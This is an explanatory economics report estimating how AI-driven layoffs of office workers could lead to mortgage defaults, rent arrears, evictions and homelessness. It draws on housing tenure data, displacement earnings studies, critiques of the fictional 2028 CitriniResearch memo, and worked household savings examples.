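# How an AI-driven income shock would spread through mortgages, rent, eviction and homelessness

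## How lost pay can end in a lost home

About three in four households in the United States owe rent or a mortgage payment every month, and most working-age people pay it from their wages. A household that loses a salary and cannot replace it will eventually struggle to pay, and may lose the home. This happens to some families every year, and AI could make it happen to a great many office workers at about the same time.

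An income shock is a sudden, large fall in a household's income, here caused by losing a job or moving to one that pays much less. Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do that work. This section mainly concerns white-collar workers, those in office, professional, technical, managerial or clerical jobs. Economists often rank these jobs by AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A job with a high score will not necessarily disappear. An accountant whose software now does half the bookkeeping might be laid off, or might take on twice as many clients.

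### The steps in between

After losing a salary, a household pays for housing and essentials from its savings and any remaining income, such as a partner's wage or unemployment benefit. Its months of cover are how long it can keep doing this. People extend this time by cutting other spending and borrowing on credit cards, so the damage may not appear in housing statistics for quite a while.

Owners and renters who can no longer pay face different procedures. An owner who is at least one mortgage payment (30 days) late is delinquent. Default usually means being 90 days or more behind, though some studies define it differently. After default, the lender can start foreclosure, the legal process of taking the home and selling it. The owner can avoid foreclosure by selling at almost any point before it is complete, provided the home will sell for more than the debt on it. Home equity is the home's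 value minus that debt. When equity is negative, a sale does not pay off the loan.

A renter who falls behind has no home to sell. The landlord can file a court case, called an eviction filing, but many filings end with the tenant paying up or leaving some other way. An eviction judgment is the court order that lets the landlord take the home back. Few people who lose a home become homeless, since most find a cheaper one or move in with relatives. The standard American measure of homelessness is the point-in-time count of people who are homeless on one night in January.

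At each step between lost pay and a lost home, some people go no further. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), a national survey, 23 percent of renters had been behind on rent at some point in the past year, while 2 percent had moved because of an eviction or the threat of one. That is about one such move for every eleven or twelve renters who fell behind. The ratio is rough because some evictions have nothing to do with unpaid rent, and tenants who moved in with relatives after an eviction no longer answer the survey as renters.

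Homes lost can be estimated by multiplying five figures: the number of workers displaced, the share of them who owe rent or a mortgage, the share of those whose cover runs out before their pay recovers, the share who then fall far enough behind for a lender or landlord to act, and the share of that group not rescued by a sale, aid or an agreement. Errors in these figures also multiply, so if each is 50% too high, the estimate will be more than seven times the true total. The estimate also omits spillover, meaning job or housing losses among people who were not themselves laid off. For example, a café beside an emptied office tower loses customers, and the homes of laid-off workers' neighbours lose value.

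### Who owns outright, who has a mortgage and who rents

In the fourth quarter of 2025, 65.7 percent of American households owned their home (Census Bureau, *Residential Vacancies and Homeownership Fourth Quarter 2025*, 2026). Over 2020–2024, 39.4 percent of owner-occupied homes had no mortgage, up from 34.4 percent a decade earlier (Census Bureau, *Nearly 40% of U.S. Homeowners Did Not Have a Mortgage in 2024*, 2026). These figures imply that roughly 26 percent of households own outright, 40 percent own with a mortgage and 34 percent rent. Outright owners are much safer, but not entirely safe, because they still have to pay property tax and insurance.

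Income changes the mix a great deal. The Federal Reserve survey found that 24 percent of adults with family incomes under $25,000 owned their home, against 86 percent of those at $100,000 or more. For the three-way split by income, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has state tables that rank households by income and cut them into fifths. Here are Texas and New York State, in percent of each fifth:

| Income fifth | Texas: mortgage | Texas: owns outright | Texas: rents | New York: mortgage | New York: owns outright | New York: rents |
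|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 35 | 55 | 5 | 19 | 76 |
| Second | 18 | 31 | 51 | 14 | 29 | 57 |
| Middle | 28 | 33 | 40 | 24 | 27 | 49 |
| Fourth | 42 | 28 | 30 | 44 | 24 | 31 |
| Highest | 65 | 21 | 14 | 56 | 22 | 23 |

The low-income owners without a mortgage are largely older people. Nationally, among adults with incomes under $50,000, 39 percent of those aged 60 or over own their homes without a mortgage, compared with 10 percent of younger adults. Most of the highest-income households, which include well-paid office workers, have a mortgage. A wave of white-collar layoffs would therefore affect mortgages sooner, relative to rents, than an ordinary recession that falls hardest on low-paid workers. The same tables show that households in the highest income fifth average two earners in both states, which gives them some protection because a second salary often remains after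 one layoff.

The shock would reach renters partly through young professionals, since 44 percent of adults under 30 rent and 24 percent own. Well-paid tenants have also become more common. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies counted 1.7 million more renter households with incomes of $75,000 or more in 2024 than in 2021. The shock would also spread to people who clean offices, drive commuters and serve lunches, who have very little money to spare. A household counts as burdened if rent and utilities take more than 30 percent of its income, and severely burdened if they take more than 50 percent. The center's *Ten Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Nation's Housing* (2026) reports that 83 percent of renters earning under $30,000 were burdened in 2024, and 66 percent severely so. The median household in that group had $210 a month left after paying for housing.

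The wealth gap between homeowners and renters is wider than the income gap. In *Homeowners Are Worth $458,900. Renters Are Worth $10,600*, FitzGerald (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's 2025 wealth survey to put median income at $108,900 for owners and $50,300 for renters, a ratio of about two to one. The median net worths in the title differ by a factor of more than forty. Much of owners' wealth is home equity (a median of $230,000), which they can use for mortgage payments only by selling the house or borrowing against it, and lenders are reluctant to lend to people who have just lost their salaries.

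### The scenario to test

The best-known version of the argument that AI could undermine even good mortgages is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published in February 2026 as a fictional memo dated June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and it ends by saying that some of what it describes will certainly not happen.

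In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which makes the next round of layoffs possible. Displaced workers spend less, and the firms that sold to them protect their margins by using more AI and fewer staff. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the stock market has fallen 38 percent from its peak. One character, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year, looks for work for six months and then drives for Uber, making $45,000.

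In the memo's scenario, well-paid households live on savings for two or three quarters, then draw on home-equity credit lines, retirement accounts and credit cards, all while paying the mortgage on time. Missed payments then climb in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin. Over a year, home prices fall 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin, partly because potential buyers are losing income too. The borrowers in trouble put 20 percent down and have excellent credit scores, around 780. By this account, the loans behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the outset, whereas in 2028 "the loans were good on day one" and borrowers lost their salaries later. The memo's next question is whether prime mortgages, those made to the safest borrowers, are still sound in a market of about $13 trillion.

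That figure is consistent with official data compiled by the website Wealth in America, which put home mortgage debt at $13.77 trillion at the end of 2025. This total covers the whole market and doesn't show how much is at risk. Owners' equity in the same Federal Reserve accounts was $34.15 trillion, so debt was under 30 percent of the homes' value.

Even inside the fiction, delinquencies stay well below 2008 levels, with a real mortgage crisis only a possibility for later in the year. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Someone who put 20 percent down and then saw the price fall by 11 percent still owes 80 on a home worth 89. Selling costs of 6 percent leave a little under 4. That owner loses most of the down payment, and probably the home, but can repay the bank without a foreclosure. A buyer who put down 3.5 percent could not. (This ignores any price changes in other years, which could push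 the result either way.)

The unemployment rate would also understate the strain, because a product manager who loses that job and drives for Uber still counts as employed. The memo dismisses history too quickly. It lists collapses of a single industry in a single region, such as oil in Texas in the 1980s and cars in Michigan in 2009, among the causes of past mortgage crises, but says that none of those causes apply. A technology hub whose main employers cut staff permanently would be in much the same position as Michigan, though with higher salaries.

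### The replies

The fullest rebuttal came two days later in Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm. It begins with the labour market of the time, when unemployment was 4.28 percent and job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year. Surveys suggested that daily use of AI at work was stable. Flight also argues that a technology able to improve itself does not spread through firms as fast as it improves, because reorganising a company is slow and costly. New technologies have usually followed an S-curve, spreading slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. Replacing office work on a large scale would also take far more computing power, and if its price rose above the cost of a human for some task, firms would stop replacing people in that task.

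These are good reasons to doubt a 2028 date, but weaker reasons to expect no large displacement. The postings and survey figures describe early 2026, and a survey of how many people use AI each day can miss a company that uses software agents to run a department with half the staff. The computing limit depends on the price per task, which for many tasks may stay far below what a professional is paid, even when demand is high.

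Flight argues that if output rises, spending must be rising somewhere, whether in consumption, investment, government or exports, so an economy cannot boom in the statistics while overall demand collapses. Profits count too, because their owners spend them, invest them or pay tax on them. This is a fair objection to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that never reaches households, but it does not defeat the memo's scenario, in which real output is shrinking by 2027. Even if total spending holds up because shareholders and data-centre builders spend more, that does not pay a laid-off analyst's mortgage. If the argument is right, though, the first round of layoffs sets off far fewer further losses.

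Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, counts the economist Tyler Cowen and the columnist Robert Armstrong among the sceptics, but reports that Armstrong saw one thing in the scenario's favour, the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Cheaper goods raise the purchasing power of people on lower pay, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in an earlier piece on the memo, *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. That helps them buy groceries and software, but a fixed-rate mortgage payment is a set number of dollars, so it takes a bigger share of a smaller salary however cheap everything else becomes.

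Citadel Securities concludes that a lasting collapse in demand would require, among other things, near-total replacement of labour and no government response. That may well be right, but a serious housing problem would require much less. A few hundred thousand households in a few cities would be enough if their pay stayed low and their help ran out. Flight's reply does not cover mortgages or rent, so it does not test the narrower claim about good loans whose borrowers lose their salaries.

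### What the answer turns on

Whether a household keeps its home depends largely on how long its income stays down. Owners with a mortgage spent a median of 21.4 percent of their income on housing in 2024, according to the Census Bureau's *The Cost of Homeownership Continues to Rise* (2025). If an owner at the median lost half their income, that share would rise to 43 percent, which would be hard, though many could still pay it. If they lost three quarters, as in the product manager's case, it would rise to 86 percent, which no household can sustain for long. Savings can cover the gap for six months, but not for six years.

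What happens when the cover runs out depends on the owner's equity and savings. Economists still dispute how much defaults are due to a shortage of cash and how much to negative equity, but an owner with plenty of equity can sell if there is a buyer. The Harvard Joint Center's figures suggest buyers may be hard to find. Sales of existing homes have hovered just over 4 million a year, the lowest in three decades, and buying the median-priced home now takes an income above $120,000. Many people who earn that much do work that AI might take over, so the same shock could also reduce the number of buyers.

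One form of relief is unemployment insurance (UI), a weekly payment to people who lost a job through no fault of their own. Each state caps its amount and duration. The cap on the amount makes the replacement rate, which is the benefit as a share of the lost wage, low for well-paid workers. Mortgage lenders can also offer relief. Forbearance is a lender's agreement to pause or reduce payments for a time, with the missed amount still owed, while a loan modification permanently changes the mortgage to lower the monthly payment. Forbearance suits borrowers whose old salary is coming back, but it mostly gives others time to sell or get a modification. The 2028 memo similarly criticizes public benefits because governments designed them for temporary job losses.

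No past episode combines all of these conditions, but several contain one or two of them. The Great Recession combined mass unemployment with falling home prices, so it provides evidence on how much home equity matters. Plant closures and other concentrated layoffs provide the best evidence on lasting pay losses and on what happens to a town's housing when a large employer leaves. During the pandemic, job losses were sudden and enormous, but governments and lenders responded with large benefits, forbearance, rental aid and eviction bans, so researchers can estimate how many households those measures kept in their homes. The workers in these episodes were often paid less than those AI might displace and had smaller savings and mortgages, so their outcomes need adjusting before they are applied to AI-driven layoffs.

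## Estimating who loses income, how much and for how long

Estimating how many people would lose their homes because of AI requires first turning a claim such as "AI will replace a fifth of analysts" into an estimate of lost income. That takes three numbers: how many people lose a job or never get one they would otherwise have had, how much pay each of them loses, and how many months the loss lasts. Multiplying them gives total lost pay, but the three separate numbers matter more for housing than the total. A hundred people who each lose 10 percent of their pay for five years lose as much in total as ten equally paid people who lose all of it for the same period, but most of the hundred will keep their homes.

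One person's loss can be measured in months of old pay. Someone who spends six months out of work and then earns 10 percent less loses 11.4 months of old pay over five years (six while out of work and 5.4 over the remaining 54 months). When a job is never offered, the person who would have taken it loses the difference between what it would have paid and what they earn instead. That is usually less than a whole salary, and layoff statistics don't include it.

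### Exposure scores are not layoff rates

People often estimate who will lose income from an exposure score. Most of these scores start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. The widely used version that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024 rates each task by whether a language model could halve the time it takes. It doesn't measure what employers do with the saved time. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) treat exposure as often necessary for AI-driven displacement but never sufficient.

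Exposure scores are informative about AI use. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of roughly 0.67 between an occupation's predicted exposure and how much its workers actually use AI. But use can lead to very different results. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports that demand for writing, translation and similar work on online freelance platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent, while the effects in Denmark's labour market were smaller than 1 percent. A client on a freelance platform can stop buying translations immediately, whereas an employer has to work around contracts, customers and habits. The review criticises exposure measures for capturing whether automation is feasible but ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast it happens.

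Some papers use the word "displacement" for what is only an exposure score. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) projects that 93.2 percent of 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and administration will cross a "moderate-risk" threshold in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The score multiplies four numbers for each task: its weight in the occupation, AI's ability to do it, how far an AI agent could finish it without a person, and an assumed adoption rate. Only the adoption rate changes over time. It works out at about 60 percent in 2025 and 91 percent in 2030 for the Bay Area, so the whole rise in "risk" between those years comes from the adoption curve the paper assumes. Judges are among the highest-scoring occupations. The score may fairly describe their paperwork, but it is a poor forecast of their employment.

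Treating high exposure as job loss also overstates the scale. Manning and Aguirre count 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) puts the number of people displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025 at 7.4 million, or about 2.5 million a year. At that rate, it would take about fifteen years to displace 37.1 million people.

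The share of jobs lost therefore has to be an explicit assumption. Even if employers cut only 5 percent of those 37.1 million jobs in a year, almost 1.9 million people would lose work on top of the usual 2.5 million.

### The labour market in late 2026

The national figures show nothing on that scale so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. But *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000. An ageing workforce and lower immigration leave fewer people looking for work, so the unemployment rate can stay low while hiring is weak. Insurance, which employs many clerks in exposed jobs, had lost jobs for 13 months in a row. Forecasts for 2027 put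 unemployment between about 4.1 and 4.5 percent.

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew about 10 percent, and the paper finds no widespread displacement across the economy.

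Two of the paper's own checks weaken the result. The decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, halves from 18 percentage points to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The gap from 2022 to 2024 is also much smaller in a national survey than in the payroll data, at about 2 points compared with 13, and the survey figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But within professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points, so the larger figure seems the better guide for white-collar work.

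Higher unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations isn't necessarily caused by AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation and state is claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, that chance began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and then levelled off. Relative to other occupations, it moved with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once the paper accounts for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explains almost nothing more.

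Unemployment claims count people who lost a job, so they miss a 23-year-old who was never hired. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. In that data too, people who graduated from 2021 onward were already entering AI-exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is very unlikely to have started the decline.

AI may still have prolonged the decline in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is now too large to be only a reversal of the pandemic hiring boom. By their count, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the boom and have since lost 30. Their estimate did not change when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, they measured that sensitivity using rate changes before 2020,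 which worked mainly through goods industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office employers.

For housing, the cause of weak graduate hiring matters mostly because it affects how long the income loss lasts. If high interest rates froze hiring, lower rates should revive it, and a graduate's income loss would last a year or two. If software now does the work firms used to give beginners, those jobs may not come back.

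### Fewer hires reach renters before mortgage holders

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as it has in the least exposed occupations. Somebody who never gets a job has no mortgage payments to miss, so this kind of shock first affects young renters and people who hoped to buy. They stay with parents, share a flat, rent somewhere cheaper or put off buying. Few of these responses would appear in foreclosure or eviction records. Graduates without a work history also often cannot claim unemployment benefits.

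The 19 percent figure also overstates the income lost. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss in exposed ones. Many of those who missed out on an exposed job are presumably working elsewhere and losing only the difference in pay. That difference can be enough to price someone out of a flat in an expensive city, and the regional pattern is consistent with this. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 21 percent in the West and 13 percent in the Northeast, but 7 to 9 percent in the South and Midwest.

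A hiring freeze affects mortgage holders later. With fewer first-time buyers, owners who need to sell face weaker demand. People who lose a job for ordinary reasons also go longer without pay because there are fewer openings. Layoffs may affect mortgage holders more directly too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that workers with degrees who are exposed to AI are losing jobs at higher rates.

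### How long pay stays down after a mass layoff

If layoffs do come, the best guide to lasting losses is research on people who lost jobs because their employer shrank or closed. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used Pennsylvania's payroll tax records from 1974 to 1986. They took workers with at least six years at one firm who left when that firm's employment had fallen 30 percent or more below its peak, and compared them with workers who stayed in their jobs throughout. These are the average annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, for the group that left at the end of 1981:

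| | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed in their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned a little less in the 1970s than workers who kept their jobs, so their loss is measured by how much that gap grew. By 1986 it had grown by about $5,200 a year, or 24 percent of their earlier pay. Across all the displaced workers they studied, Jacobson and colleagues estimated that annual earnings five years after separation were still about 25 percent lower because of the job loss. Even workers who found new jobs in the same industry had large losses.

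The 25 percent loss overstates the financial strain on someone with an existing fixed-rate mortgage. It compares displaced workers' earnings with what they would have earned, including raises, but a fixed mortgage payment does not rise with pay. Compared with their own past earnings, the workers in the table earned about 10 percent less in 1986, after inflation. The 25 percent figure is closer to right for renters, because rents tend to rise with other tenants' incomes.

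The estimate is too low in another respect, because Jacobson and colleagues dropped the roughly 25 percent of displaced workers who never again had earnings in the state's records. They could not tell the long-term unemployed from people who had moved away or become self-employed. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have added about 15 percentage points to the loss. Those who really had no work are the most likely to have lost a home.

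Davis and von Wachter extended the evidence to the whole country with Social Security records in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). Over twenty years, with later losses discounted, men displaced in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of their earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. An AI shock large enough to raise unemployment would therefore deepen the losses of the workers it displaced.

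Later studies mostly find that the loss lasts, but their estimates of its size differ. *Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement* (Kodrzycki, 2007) had an unusually good comparison group, Massachusetts workers whose employers laid them off in the early 1990s and then unexpectedly called them back. Ten years later, similar workers who had lost their jobs permanently earned 11 to 17 percent less than this group. *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?*, from Boston College's Center for Retirement Research, found long-run losses of roughly 30 to 40 percent for both Black and White workers across three recessions. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) put the usual range at 15 to 25 percent.

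Averages from mass layoffs probably understate the income losses of people who are actually laid off, because the samples include some who quit. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2025) uses Canadian records that give the reason for each separation, and finds that layoffs lead to larger and longer losses than quits do. Workers laid off before the main wave also fare worse, and tend to be less productive.

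### White-collar workers

Three quarters of the displaced workers in the Pennsylvania study came from manufacturing, so office workers might recover differently. The evidence on whether they recover better is divided. Manning and Aguirre cite Braga's finding that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their wages and high-school dropouts 3 percent, apparently because graduates had more skills that only their old firm valued. They also cite Athey and colleagues, who found that more educated workers in Sweden had smaller losses. A study by Neffke and colleagues may explain part of the difference. It found that displaced workers who moved into more demanding occupations caught up within seven years, while those who moved into less demanding ones never did.

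A laid-off accountant usually looks for another accounting job, and almost all research on how laid-off workers recover comes from periods when other firms still had such jobs. If AI shrinks the occupation everywhere at once, more people have to take lower-paid work.

The recent figures have worsened for workers in general. Of the 3.3 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025 after at least three years in their job, 66.1 percent were working again in January 2026, almost the same as in the previous survey. But among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, only 49 percent earned at least their old pay, compared with 62 percent two years earlier. (The survey covers people who lost jobs at any point in three years, so 66.1 percent is not a one-year re-employment rate.)

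Displaced office workers show no special advantage in finding new work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives re-employment rates of 65.3 percent for management and professional occupations and 69.2 percent for sales and office occupations, which it considers little different from those for other groups. Among people displaced from finance firms, and from professional and technical services, 31 percent were still unemployed, compared with 18 percent of all displaced workers. Those industry figures include receptionists and cleaners as well as analysts, and the finance sample is small.

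Some people who found new work have also taken pay cuts. Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Revelio Labs that 40 percent of white-collar workers who changed jobs in late 2025 took a cut of more than 10 percent, the highest share in at least a decade. The estimate covers all job changers, including some who left by choice.

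### Who could least adapt

Manning and Aguirre wanted to know which exposed workers would have most trouble if they did lose their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, covering about 96 percent of the workforce, on four things: typical savings, how well the skills transfer to other (preferably growing) occupations, how dense the local job market is, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. They averaged the four with equal weight and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. A few of the most exposed occupations show how far apart the rankings can be:

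| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |
| Office clerks, general | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants* | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |

*Except legal, medical and executive.

Financial analysts and office clerks have the same exposure score, but clerks have much less capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Their share of local workers is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois.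 It is below the national average in San Jose, Seattle and San Francisco, although the 2028 memo predicts that mortgage trouble will begin in cities like these.

Both could be right, because the index leaves out monthly housing costs. Manning and Aguirre also exclude home equity from their measure of savings. A software manager with $60,000 in the bank and a $6,000 mortgage payment ranks far above a clerk with $5,000 and a $900 rent. If each spent their savings only on housing, the manager's would cover ten payments and the clerk's between five and six, so the manager is better off, but by less than the index suggests. The index also ranks whole occupations, so it misses individual cases such as a marketing manager with no savings.

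In *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) identified 30.6 million highly exposed workers. One in five, more than 6 million, lived in a household with less than 80 percent of its area's median income. Half of these lower-income workers had jobs in office and administrative support, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers. The total is close to Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million, but the two groups differ because Manning and Aguirre rank occupations, while Kneebone and Holmes use household income. A secretary married to a surgeon would count only in Manning and Aguirre's total. For rent, the household measure is probably better, because a second income can pay it.

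### Three shocks to carry forward

The rest of the estimate uses the three fixed cases below, which assume no unemployment benefits and measure every loss against the worker's old pay.

| Shock | Time without pay | Pay afterwards | Old pay lost in first year | Old pay lost over five years | People affected per 1,000 office jobs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 months | 10% lower | 6.6 months | 11.4 months | 1,000 |
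| Long | 12 months | 30% lower | 12 months | 26.4 months | 1,000 |
| Long with spillover | 12 months | 30% lower | 12 months | 26.4 months | 1,500 |

On a salary of $100,000, the short shock costs $95,000 over five years and the long one $220,000. The short shock is fairly close to what displaced workers experience now, given that about half of those back in full-time work match their old pay. The long shock is severe, with 2.2 years of pay lost over five years, compared with Davis and von Wachter's recession average of 2.8 years of pay over twenty. It represents the case where similar jobs are disappearing everywhere. It is still much milder than the 75 percent pay cut of the memo's product manager, which is one character's loss rather than a group average.

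The spillover version adds one lost service job for every two lost office jobs, a ratio that needs checking against places that lost many jobs at once. It assumes that the service workers also go a year without pay and take a 30 percent pay cut. That may be too harsh, though service workers in the displacement survey found new work no faster than managers and professionals did. If the 500 service workers earned $40,000 each, they would add only a fifth to the total pay lost but half to the number of people who might miss a housing payment.

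## Working out how long a household can keep paying

The short and long shocks leave a worker without pay for 6 and 12 months. Whether a household can keep up its housing payments for that long depends on its months of cover:

**Months of cover = liquid savings ÷ (essential monthly spending − remaining income)**

Liquid savings are money a household can spend within a few days without losing much of its value, mainly bank balances. Essential spending covers the rent or mortgage, food, utilities, insurance, transport, childcare and minimum payments on other debts. Remaining income is what still comes in after the layoff. A household with $12,000 saved, $4,000 a month of essential spending and $1,000 a month still coming in has a monthly shortfall of $3,000, so it can keep paying for four months. If remaining income covers essential spending, the savings do not run out.

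Savings only delay missed payments if the next job pays too little to cover essentials. A second useful figure is therefore the largest lasting pay cut a household could absorb, which is the share of its old take-home pay that it doesn't need for essentials.

### Two example households

Both of these households are invented, and each has one earner.

| | Owner | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly take-home pay | $9,000 | $2,900 ($3,400 before tax) |
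| Mortgage or rent | $2,950 | $1,200 |
| Other essentials | $3,550 | $1,500 |
| Left over in a normal month | $2,500 | $200 |
| Liquid savings | $30,000 | $900 |
| Cover with no income | 4.6 months | about ten days |
| Largest lasting pay cut they can absorb | 28% | 7% |

The renter's ten days is based on average daily spending, but rent is due all at once. The renter's $900 doesn't cover the next $1,200 payment, so they fall behind within a month of the last pay cheque.

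Under the short shock, with no unemployment benefits, the owner needs $39,000 to cover six months of essentials and ends up $9,000 behind. A new job at 10 percent less pay brings in $8,100 a month, $1,600 more than the essentials, so the owner catches up in about six months. Covering the whole $9,000 by skipping mortgage payments would mean missing three, the usual threshold for default, but an owner who puts some of it on a credit card may miss only one or two.

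The long shock is far worse. Food and other essentials alone cost $42,600 over the year, so the owner would run out of money even without paying the mortgage at all. The new job, at 30 percent less, brings in $6,300 against costs of $6,500. (Tax takes a smaller share of a smaller salary, so the real figure would probably be slightly higher, but closing a $200 gap doesn't pay off a year of debts.)

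Even in the short shock, the renter goes six months without pay and then takes a job that pays 10 percent less than the old one. The new job brings in $2,610 a month, $90 less than the essentials cost. The renter would need a cheaper home or a better-paying job to stop falling further behind.

The renter's payment in the example is typical, and the owner's is high. In the Federal Reserve's *Housing* figures for 2025, the median rent was $1,200 and the median mortgage payment was $1,600, including any property tax and insurance that owners pay through the lender. Among owners who had moved in 2024 or 2025, the median mortgage payment was $2,300, and in the West it was $2,950. The owner in the example is therefore like a recent buyer in a region with expensive homes. If the same household had bought years ago and paid $1,600, its cover would be 5.8 months, and the job paying 30 percent less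 would leave it with $1,150 to spare each month.

### What can stretch the cover

Severance pay adds to savings. Two months of take-home pay would bring the owner's savings to $48,000, enough for 7.4 months of cover. A second earner reduces the monthly gap instead, which can help much more. Even without severance, cover would be 8.6 months if a partner who kept working earned $3,000 of the household's $9,000, and 15 months if the partner earned $4,500. But a partner who also does office work may be at risk in the same wave of layoffs.

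Shares are easy to sell, but they may be worth less by the time a household needs the money. If the example owner held the whole $30,000 in shares and they fell by 38 percent, as the stock market does in the fictional 2028 memo, the money would cover 2.9 months instead of 4.6.

Home equity is much harder to spend. According to the JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Trading Equity for Liquidity* (2019), owners who want to borrow against their home need a satisfactory credit score, enough equity and often cash for closing costs. A credit line opened before the layoff is more useful, although lenders can freeze it if the home's value falls sharply or the borrower's finances get much worse. Borrowing also adds a monthly payment to the household's essential spending.

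Most well-paid workers have retirement accounts, but withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur a 10 percent penalty as well as income tax. Few laid-off people use them. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey results, *Savings and Investments*, 9 percent of non-retired adults who had been laid off had cashed out retirement money in the past year, compared with 4 percent of others. It seems best to leave these accounts out of the basic calculation and count them as a reserve that some households will use.

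### What households have saved

In the same survey, 55 percent of adults said they had set aside enough for three months of expenses. Another 15 percent could have got through three months by borrowing, selling things or using other savings, and 30 percent could not have managed it at all. Savings rise steeply with income, as the table shows. The table's figures on unpaid bills come from the Federal Reserve's *Economic Hardships* results.

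| Family income | Three months' expenses saved (%) | Retirement account, non-retired adults (%) | Did not pay all bills last month (%) | Renters behind on rent in past year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 21 | 15 | 34 | 33 |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 39 | 38 | 26 | 31 |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 55 | 65 | 13 | 17 |
| $100,000 or more | 75 | 89 | 7 | 5 |

Education makes a similar difference. In the Federal Reserve's *Report on the Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households*, 72 percent of people with a bachelor's degree had three months of expenses saved, compared with 42 percent of those who stopped at high school. Only 37 percent of adults under 30 had that much, and hiring in AI-exposed jobs has already weakened for this group.

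These answers are probably too optimistic. Only half of adults said they could pay for a $2,000 emergency using savings, yet 55 percent said they had set aside three months of expenses, which for most families is much more than $2,000. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people were counting money, such as retirement funds, that they would use only after losing a job.

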